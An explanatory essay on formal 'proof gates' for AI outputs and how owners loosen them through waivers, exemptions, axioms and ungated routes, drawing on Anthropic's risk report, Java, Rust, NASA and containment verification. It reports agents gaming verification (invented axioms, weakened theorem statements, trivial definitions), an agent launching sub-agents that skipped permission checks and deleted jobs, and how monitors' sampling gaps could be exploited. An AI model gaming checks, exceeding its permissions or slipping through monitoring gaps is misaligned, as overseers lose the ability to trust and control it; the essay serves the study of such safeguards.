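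Some projects also demand evidence before anyone edits a rule. Sun and colleagues' system accepts an agent's claim that an internal contract is false only if a machine confirms a counterexample, and otherwise gives the agent more time. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), an agent that finds a goal unprovable drafts an exact change and explains why it is unavoidable, and a person reviews the change before anyone applies it. *AI4SLT* (2026) shows why human review matters, since three false goals survived several rounds of an AI system checking its own work until a person constructed counterexamples.

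Each of these checks examines one change at a time, so a series of small changes can still weaken the specification. A shop that raises its damage allowance by $5 every year will be paying $50 after ten years, even if each increase looked reasonable. The owner should compare every new version with the original rule as well as with the last one. *Formal Conjectures* makes this easy for its benchmark, because the team never alters a released version and puts corrections only in the next one.

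Complaints about a gate, like complaints about a chatbot, will mostly concern rules that are too strict. The audit of *Formal Conjectures* examined a sample whether or not anyone had complained, which is how it found statements that were too weak. An owner who revises a specification only after complaints will keep loosening it, even if every change is a fair correction, and won't fix the places where it was too weak from the start. In the closest parallel among chatbots, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier, both correcting them and reducing the safety margin.

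## Would pressure lead to waivers and exempted outputs?

An owner who doesn't want to rewrite a rule can keep it and let some outputs past it. The shop's manager could waive the rule for a single output, such as the $65 refund for the damaged parcel, by releasing it manually and writing down why. Or the shop could exempt a class of outputs, such as refunds under $20, by no longer sending them through the gate. A person reviews each waived refund but none of the exempted ones. If sales double, the manager has to make twice as many waiver decisions, while the number of unchecked refunds doubles without any new decision.

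### Eleven months without biology classifiers

The best-documented exemption from a refusal classifier appears in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14. Anthropic first released models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025. From then until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

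The cause was a flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of what the classifiers would have caught, so reviewers saw no sign of a problem. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the first category of would-be weapon makers in Anthropic's scheme. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

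Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search what people had typed during the period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people are paid to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found a handful of conversations that could serve good or harmful ends, but no clearly concerning misuse. They also read 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, which give little idea of what Sonnet 5 missed outside red-teaming. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

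The discovery changed one of Anthropic's risk ratings. The company's February report had not considered the feedback platforms, and it rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon "very low". Anthropic now says that risk was "low", according to the security blog rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's August report also raised the rating for misalignment, the risk of a model itself acting harmfully, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes that separate decision to recent cybersecurity incidents.

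The gap was an oversight, not a response to complaints, so it is not evidence that pressure loosens safeguards. It does show how an exemption can last. Contractors whose requests were not blocked had no reason to object, and the missing classifiers went unnoticed for eleven months.

An exemption can also become more dangerous without anyone changing it. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets software use a model directly. For about two weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, with no biology classifiers set to block. The exemption applied to the platform, so it covered each stronger model added there.

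The blogger thezvi (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that someone who claims to have bypassed the classifiers may well have found a route that has none, rather than a prompt that defeats them. A proof gate could be bypassed in the same way, because ordinary software decides which outputs to send to it. A flag in that software could exempt a whole platform, even though every proof the gate accepted would still be correct.

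### Exemptions granted on purpose

Some users need a model without its safeguards. A tester measuring how well a model can attack computers learns little if a classifier stops every attempt. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that cyber evaluators and some early-access partners therefore work with reduced safeguards, much as vetted users do in the verification programs.

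In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking exercise 122 times on several models that lacked their usual safeguards but had internet access. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets. According to rud.is, the most serious case was an attempt to hide malicious code inside a genuine fix to an open-source project. The results don't show whether the classifiers would have stopped the attempts. But the exemption had removed one protection, and the exercise then relied on others that its organisers hadn't fully put in place.

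Anthropic kept the exemption. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, then resumed them after asking the testers to commit to practices such as sealed test environments and live monitoring that can end a run. The owner of a proof gate could similarly apply a lighter check to an exempted class instead of no check.

An exemption can also spread from one agent to another. According to rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster that held very sensitive resources. Old instructions, probably not intended for that cluster, led the agent to start other agents with a setting that skips permission checks, and no monitoring covered them. People found out when one of these agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm it. The company now has controls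 that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks.

### Reviewers who dismiss warnings

Anthropic's checks on its training tasks resemble a system of waivers. Its models train on automatically scored tasks, and a flawed task may reward cheating. Monitors flag suspicious tasks, and a person decides each case. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing tasks faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use, and reinstated those only after repairs. Even so, it found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false positives, which kept flawed tasks in training longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

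Reviewers at a proof gate could easily fall into the same habit. The hypothetical gate described earlier leaves 400 outputs undecided each day, ten of which violate the specification. If a person spends five minutes on each, the reviews take 33 hours a day, the work of at least four people. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it will be right 390 times out of 400. Almost anyone who was right that often would learn to read less carefully.

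Raising the gate's time limit, as in the earlier example, would cut review time to about eight hours a day. Refuted outputs differ because the reviewer already has a counterexample, so waiving one means deciding that the rule is wrong in this case. If reviewers keep waiving outputs for the same reason, the owner should probably correct the rule.

### Java's verification switch

Java also has a gate. Developers usually distribute Java programs as bytecode, instructions for a virtual computer. Before the Java system runs bytecode from outside its own core, a verifier checks, for example, that no instruction treats a number as a memory address. Since Java 6, the compiler has recorded the types of data at key points in the bytecode, so the verifier can confirm them instead of working them out.

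For many years, anyone who started a Java program could turn the verifier off by adding `-Xverify:none` or `-noverify` to the command. People usually did this to shorten start-up, and seldom because the verifier had rejected anything. There seems to be no survey of how many did. The practice was accepted enough that Spring Boot, a popular toolkit for web applications, for a time added the option automatically when developers ran programs from its build tools.

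Java's developers deprecated both options in JDK 13, released in September 2019, and warned that they might remove them. The release notes point users to an alternative, in which Java verifies the program's classes once, stores them in an archive and starts from the archive without repeating the check. This made startup faster and kept the guarantee. An owner under pressure to exempt slow outputs from a proof gate may be able to do something similar if the outputs repeat, because a stored proof takes little time to check again.

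### Unchecked code in Rust

The compiler for the programming language Rust rejects ordinary code that could misuse memory. It can't check some necessary operations, so programmers may put them in a block marked *unsafe*. The block allows a few extra operations, such as reading memory through an unchecked address, and the compiler's other checks still apply inside it.

Astrauskas, Matheja and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Programmers Use Unsafe Rust?*, found unsafe code in 23.6% of 31,867 published Rust packages. The Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* (2024) found it in 19.1% of about 127,000. The surveys chose their packages differently, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the use of unsafe code declined, but nothing in them suggests a rush to avoid the compiler's checks. Most of the uses the Foundation counted call code written in other languages, such as C, which the Rust compiler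 can't check.

Exceptions affect many more packages than the ones that contain them. *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?* (Evans, Campbell and Soffa, 2020) reports that fewer than 30% of packages used Rust's `unsafe` keyword, but more than half depended, directly or indirectly, on a package that did. If an AI system assembles software from parts, a verification gate that allows exceptions in a fifth of them could lead to exceptions in most of the finished products.

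Rust gives a project some control over *unsafe* blocks. One line at the top of a package makes the compiler reject them there, and a reviewer can find those in other packages by searching for the word.

### Waivers in engineering

Safety-critical industries have formal processes for waivers. Under MISRA C, a set of C coding rules that began in the car industry, a project may never break a mandatory rule, but it may break a required one if someone with authority approves a documented deviation that gives the reason and the place in the code. Chip designers keep similar records, called waiver files, of warnings they have decided to accept. The OpenTitan project, which develops an open-source security chip, publishes its waiver files with a comment beside each entry.

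A formal procedure doesn't keep waivers rare. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reported that NASA's list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure could destroy the space shuttle and its crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, or 77%, because it granted one whenever it couldn't redesign or replace a part. More than 36% of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. These waivers accepted hardware hazards, not failed proofs, but the owner of a proof gate faces a similar decision when an output cannot pass and the work must go on.

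The earlier shuttle disaster, the Challenger accident of January 1986, shows what can happen when one person may waive the same rule repeatedly. In 1985 NASA placed a constraint on launches after hot gas had damaged seals in a booster joint. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, the constraint was waived six consecutive times before Challenger's last flight, and the senior officials in the launch review knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. Each waiver covered a single launch, but together they amounted to an exemption that no one had argued for.

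### Placeholders and added axioms

Proof assistants such as Lean have exceptions of their own. A mathematician who is still working on a long proof can write the word *sorry* where a step is missing, and Lean then treats the step as done. It will do this even for a false statement:

    theorem refund_ok (price : Nat) : price + 5 ≤ price := by sorry

This states that any price plus five is no greater than the price. Lean accepts it with a warning that the declaration uses *sorry*, and later proofs can rely on it. The *sorry* placeholder invokes a special axiom, which appears in Lean's record of what each theorem depends on.

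An author can also declare an axiom directly, and Lean gives no warning because adding axioms is a normal part of mathematics. Most ordinary Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms, so a gate can check each proof's axiom list and reject any proof that uses others. Another shortcut, *native_decide*, runs a compiled program and accepts its answer as proof. It also appears in the axiom list, because the proof then depends on the whole compiler being correct.

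The number of placeholders is a poor measure of how often people abuse them. Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures* contains a great many because nobody has proved the open problems in it. Whether a placeholder can remain in a finished product matters more. Isabelle, an older proof assistant, accepts its own version of *sorry* during interactive work, but an ordinary final build fails if one remains. AI agents have made such rules more important, as the one that invented axioms for the cryptographic library showed.

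The table compares who can make each exception and what trace it leaves.

| Exception | Who can make it | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Java verification switched off | Anyone who starts the program | An option in the start-up command |
| Unsafe block in Rust | The programmer, unless the package forbids it | A keyword in the code |
| Deviation from a required MISRA rule | An approver in the organisation | A written record |
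| Waiver for a critical shuttle part | NASA managers | An entry in a central list |
| *sorry* in Lean | The author of the proof | A warning and an entry in the list of axioms |
| Added axiom in Lean | The author of the proof | An entry in the list of axioms |

In these cases people made exceptions mainly because the check was slow, the checker couldn't handle the work, or nobody knew how to comply. Irritation alone explains few of them. Better provers and faster checks should therefore remove much of the demand for exceptions at a proof gate, as stored verification did for Java. They won't help in cases like Rust's calls into C, where the proof depends on a fact the checker has no access to. There the owner will probably grant exceptions for as long as the gate exists, though it's unclear how many.

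The person who wants the output released shouldn't be able to grant the exception. Rust's unsafe blocks work tolerably well because the programmers who write them often have to fix the resulting bugs, and colleagues read the code. An AI agent trying to get its output past a gate has no comparable stake, and it can write placeholders much faster than a person can. Software can refuse them all, provided the owner doesn't give the agent control of that software.

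### Outputs that no gate reads

Advice, summaries and most conversation are outside a proof gate from the start, because nobody can write a useful specification for them. LeanGuard, for example, checks an agent's tool calls but not the agent's messages to customers, which can still do harm.

Text can have the same effect as an action the gate would have blocked. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible in 2024 and awarded about C$650 in damages. A gate on the payment system would have correctly blocked the refund under the written policy, but the airline would still have owed the money.

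No study of proof gates has shown whether work would move into such gaps when a gate gets in the way, but experience with older safeguards suggests that some of it would. US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and so many customers split their deposits to stay below the limit that Congress made the practice a crime in 1986. A shop that exempted refunds under $20 would invite the same splitting, since 26 refunds of $19.99 come to more than $500. The eBPF developers who have a privileged process load programs for an unprivileged container are moving work to a route with fewer restrictions, though the verifier still checks the programs.

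Java is again the closest parallel in software. Its developers built a class called *sun.misc.Unsafe* for the language's own internals. It gives direct access to memory without Java's usual protection, and outside programmers used it because it was fast. Mastrangelo, Ponzanelli and colleagues (2015), in *Use at Your Own Risk*, examined 86,479 Java archives and found that 25% depended on unsafe third-party code. By then the developers couldn't block access to the class without breaking widely used programs. They began to deprecate its memory functions for removal only in 2024, after building safer replacements.

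AI agents might find such routes faster than programmers did. An agent that can't get a refund through the gate could ask a staff member for a manual payment. It could do this without intending to evade the gate, since asking a person for help is often the right response to a block. But if the staff member pays through a system that the gate doesn't cover, the effect is the same as an exemption.

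Owners may also watch the ungated routes less closely. rud.is lists the sampling rates of Anthropic's monitors for its internal use of AI. Outside the common agent tools, one monitor reads 0.2% of the traffic that shows signs of tool use, but only about 0.02% of everything else. If 1,000 outputs each contained the same problem, the chance of sampling at least one would be about 86% at the higher rate and 18% at the lower. It makes sense to monitor actions more closely than words, but this also makes a mistake or deliberate evasion more likely to go unnoticed in words. thezvi objects to any monitoring scheme that leaves a zone entirely unwatched, even if nobody can think of a danger there.

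A model would have to know where the gaps are to exploit them deliberately. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict which agent usage its monitoring misses. But when the company asked its recent models to guess the most important weaknesses, they didn't name the ones it was worried about. Accidental migration into the gaps seems the more immediate problem.

How much work moves to ungated outputs will depend on whether people can get the blocked result another way. A shop pays out money through few channels, and the owner can put the manual payment system behind the same gate as the tool calls, so messaging staff wouldn't get around it. A company whose AI system gives medical or legal advice can't close off the alternatives this way. If it gated the few structured outputs that a solver can check, such as dosages, users and agents who ran into refusals could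 get the same dosage in an ordinary sentence.

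## Could outsiders see a proof gate being loosened, and what would limit it?

With logging switched off, Anthropic took eleven months to notice that its biology classifiers weren't running on contractors' requests, and people outside the company had even less information. A proof gate's owner can also loosen it without announcing the change, but most such changes show up in a file or a count, and anyone who can read those records can usually work out what changed.

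### How outsiders track a classifier

Outsiders can't read a classifier's threshold, so they must infer changes from the chatbot's answers to test prompts. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this every two weeks. It asks models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues and records the refusals. The results confirmed OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less than GPT-4.1. They also revealed unannounced changes. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing many more passages about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing passages about medication abortion.

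The researchers could date both changes but could only guess at the reasons, such as the war in Gaza and a new Texas bill on abortion pills. A new threshold, retraining or a rewritten policy could each produce the same jump in refusals.

Outsiders can easily miss a small change in the threshold. If one test prompt in 1,000 scores between the old threshold and the new one, a set of 300 prompts has about a 26% chance of including at least one such prompt, and a set of 3,000 has about a 95% chance. The refusal rate that outsiders see also depends on which prompts they use. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, while Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

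### The trace each change leaves

The table shows what the invented gate described earlier would record each day after each of the five changes its owner considered.

| Change | Checked | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Released without proof | Record that changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 9,400 | 200 | 400 | 0 | None |
| Longer time limit | 10,000 | 9,700 | 200 | 100 | 0 | Time limit |
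| Undecided outputs released | 10,000 | 9,400 | 200 | 400 | 400 | Rule for undecided outputs |
| One clause weakened | 10,000 | 9,550 | 50 | 400 | 0 | Specification file |
| 1,000 outputs exempted | 9,000 | 8,460 | 180 | 360 | 1,000 | Exemption list |
| Convenient assumption accepted | 10,000 | 9,650 | 200 | 150 | 0 | List of axioms |

Outsiders can detect two of the changes from the counts alone. If the share of outputs checked falls from 100% to 90%, someone has exempted a class of outputs from checking. If the share of released outputs without a proof rises from zero to 4%, the gate has become fail-open.

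The other changes are harder to tell apart. A longer time limit and a convenient assumption both raise the number of proofs and cut the number of undecided outputs, but the longer limit is harmless, while the assumption may let violations through. A reader can tell which was introduced only by checking the list of axioms. Refuted outputs may fall because the specification was loosened or because the agents stopped proposing refunds above the cap, and a reader would have to compare the specification files to find out.

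A shorter time limit can also loosen a gate that is already fail-open, because more outputs then go undecided and the gate releases them without a proof.

Some products already collect counts like these. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics*, Bedrock counts each type of verdict for each version of a policy, so a customer could see the undecided share rising. The counts don't show which answers the application released, because the checks only detect problems. The counts also leave out answers that the application never sent for checking, and only people with the right permissions can see them.

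Outsiders can probe a gate without access to any records. A fixed rule gives the same result every time, so one $65 refund on an undamaged $60 purchase shows that the shop no longer enforces its cap on every refund. That is much stronger evidence than a handful of refused prompts gives about a classifier. However, a customer can test the gate only by persuading the agent to propose a refund.

### Fixing the rule and the statement

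AWS's *Deploy your Automated Reasoning policy in your application* describes numbered policy versions that nobody can edit once they are saved. To save one, the customer must supply the policy's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, so the saved version is the one the customer tested. The guardrail must then point to a specific version. Staff can export each version and compare it line by line with the previous one.

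This doesn't prevent anyone from writing a weaker version and switching to it. It also records only what is in the exported policy file, which contains rules, variables and types. The confidence threshold is a guardrail setting, so an owner could lower it without creating a new policy version.

A gate also has to confirm that each proof proves the right statement. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) describes a run in which an AI prover wrote a proof that compiled, but a separate checking agent rejected it because the statement had become weaker than the planned one. For the main theorem, the system keeps the original declaration and requires the finished proof to have the same name, assumptions and conclusion. Serbanuta and colleagues required a byte-for-byte match of both the theorem and the Lean code that their software had generated around it, then re-checked the proofs from scratch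 in a clean copy of the project.

Changes to the surrounding code can change what a statement means without changing its wording. If someone redefined "price paid" as $500, the line "refund ≤ price paid" would allow refunds of up to $500 on any purchase. Reservoir's *Comparator* documents a tool that guards against this. The owner writes the statement in one file, and the submitter supplies the proof in another. The tool builds the submission in an isolated environment and checks that the statement and every definition it uses are the same in both files. It also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that Lean accepts it.

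An owner who leaves a definition for the submitter to fill in loses some of this protection. For example, a challenge might require the submitter to define an answer, expected to be "true" or "false", and prove that a conjecture is equivalent to it. The submitter can instead define the answer as the conjecture itself, which reduces the proof to one step. The documentation therefore calls for an additional reviewer, possibly human, whenever a definition is left open.

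### Listing what a proof assumes

An auditor who saved Lean's list of axioms for each release would see a new assumption as a new line. But a hostile submission could interfere with the command that prints the list. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends Comparator for high-risk cases. The company Axiom Math similarly warns that its own proof checker trusts Lean's environment, so a sufficiently creative attacker could get an invalid proof past it.

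The list shows that an assumption exists, but not whether it is true. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested such assumptions in *SWE-Proof* while building formally verified fixes for 500 real software issues. Each proof assumes certain facts about existing functions that the fix calls. Their system runs the real function on many inputs, some random and some chosen by an AI agent, and rejects the assumption if any input violates it. The travel agency could similarly check its assumption that a booking never costs more than its stated amount by comparing stated amounts with past bills, which would soon reveal the tourist tax.

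### Waivers with names and dates

A waiver list is easiest to police when each entry names a responsible person and expires. Microsoft's Azure Policy, which checks companies' cloud resources against their rules, is a working example, though it involves no proofs. An exemption can record who asked for it, who approved it and when, a ticket number and an expiry date. After that date, Azure keeps the record but stops honouring the exemption. Creating an exemption requires a special permission beyond the usual right to make changes. Exempt resources are marked as exempt in compliance reviews, so a reviewer can count them.

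A waiver with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it, whereas space shuttle waivers stayed in force by default. But the date and the names are optional in Azure, so a company has to require them. People can also renew a waiver out of habit.

Axiom Math's proof checker has an explicit list of theorems that may stay unproved. Anyone who can read the list can see whether it is growing.

### Testing a specification with broken outputs

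Comparing two versions of a specification shows that the text changed, but a reader may not realise how much more the new one accepts. An owner can measure this by keeping a set of bad outputs and running them through the gate after every change:

rejection rate = bad outputs rejected ÷ bad outputs tried.

*SpecRL* scores specifications this way, using plausible wrong answers proposed by an AI model. For a $60 purchase, the shop could keep test refunds of $61, $65, $66, $100 and $500. The original cap rejects all five. With the narrow exception for damaged parcels, the cap still rejects all five when the warehouse has recorded no damage, and three when it has. With the exception for any refund that has a reason on file, it rejects none, and that result should block the change.

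Another method plants faults in a program that has already passed verification. Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, make one small change at a time, such as replacing "less than" with "at most" or deleting a block of code, and run the verifier again. If the changed program still passes, the specification may be too weak. They tried this on 794 Dafny programs, examined 284 of the surviving faults by hand and found five weak specifications. A person has to check each surviving fault because some changes don't affect what the program does.

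Ma and colleagues also required every specification to reject the original buggy code, then had AI auditors try to write wrong code that would pass. An agent can cheat even when the specification is good. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) describes an audit that looks for programs that call the specification's own eligibility test instead of working out the eligibility rules. Such a program passes verification but provides no independent check on the rules.

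These tests catch only the failures that somebody thought to include, and Ma and colleagues state that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches what people meant. When Claude Opus 4.8, since superseded, wrote its own specifications for their tasks, only 56% passed the audit. Most of the failures specified only part of the required behaviour. An owner can also delete a test along with the rule it protects, so an outside auditor should keep a separate copy of the test set.

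### Proving the software around the AI

Containment verification proves a property of the software through which the AI acts, which avoids the need to prove each output. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that engineers should build the surrounding system so that a forbidden act can't occur, because a direct proof that an AI agent will never choose that act may be infeasible or may establish only something trivial.

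Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, applied the idea in May 2026 to PocketFlow, a small framework that receives an AI agent's decisions and carries them out. In their Dafny model, the AI is an empty procedure that may return any action whatever. Dafny then has to prove that

for every state the framework can reach, and every action the AI could return, the framework produces only permitted effects.

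The proof shows that the framework starts in a safe state and that no action can take it from a safe state to an unsafe one. If the agent asks for something forbidden, nothing happens. The proof therefore holds however capable or hostile the agent is.

PocketFlow's agent can take four types of action. The policy lets it read files only inside a workspace folder, call only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. Dafny verified each path through the framework in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Moon and Varshney also ran the compiled program on a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only the permitted ones.

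Nobody has to find a proof while the agent is working, so there is no proof budget to set and no undecided output to release. That removes two of the gate's five settings, but an owner could still loosen the other three. The theorem holds for any workspace folder, tool list and step limit, so an owner could add tools or make the whole disk the workspace without altering the proof. An outsider who saw only the theorem would not notice these changes, so the configuration file needs the same versioning as the specification.

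The specification can have gaps too. The theorem requires each file's path to start with the workspace's path. Unless other code resolves the path first, an agent could ask for "/work/../private", which starts with "/work" but leads out of it.

The guarantee also depends on every outside effect passing through the framework. Direct network access or a bug in the operating system could let an agent bypass it. Moon and Varshney add that including a general command-line tool in the interface would make the guarantee nearly worthless, because one permitted action could then do almost anything. Their proof covers one very small framework, and they leave larger ones with dozens of action types to future work.

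The policy can't express some properties, because it refers to actions, their details and the state of the system, not to the meaning of what the agent writes. It can't require the agent to be truthful or forbid it to deceive or manipulate, so an agent that never leaves its workspace can still lie to its user.

Even the tests for weak specifications missed one. Moon and Varshney had AI models write the specifications and ran three checks on each, including one for empty claims. One agent read documents from an approved list, but the specification template had fields only for files and tool calls. A model that could see the agent's code left the tool-call field empty. The rule that every recorded tool call must be on the approved list was then true because no calls were recorded, and the specification passed all three checks. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that each safety rule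 has something to apply to.

### When the owner wants a weaker rule

None of these safeguards stops an owner who openly chooses a weaker rule. If the shop raises its refund cap to $500, it can save the new policy as a numbered version, prove without new axioms that each refund complies with exactly that version, and update its test set to match. The change would pass every safeguard, and the gate would let through refunds that the old one blocked. The records would show who made the decision and when, which may discourage a careless change but not a deliberate one.

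The safeguards also do little for people who can't see the records. The owner normally keeps policy versions, verdict counts and waivers in a private account, and these tools don't require the owner to publish them. Outsiders therefore depend on what the owner announces, as they did when Anthropic described its August change to the biology classifier with a diagram and one overall percentage.

An owner may have good reason to keep a policy secret, since publishing a refund policy, for example, could help fraudsters. As a compromise, the owner could publish only the policy's hash. Outsiders would then see when the policy changed, but not whether it had become looser or stricter. They would also have to trust that the gate was running the policy behind the hash, unless an auditor with access confirmed it.

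People are better protected if they have their own copy of the rule. The family in the travel example could check the agent's proofs against its own copy of the contract, so the agency couldn't quietly raise the €2,000 cap. A patient whose records an agent might expose usually has neither the rule nor the proofs.
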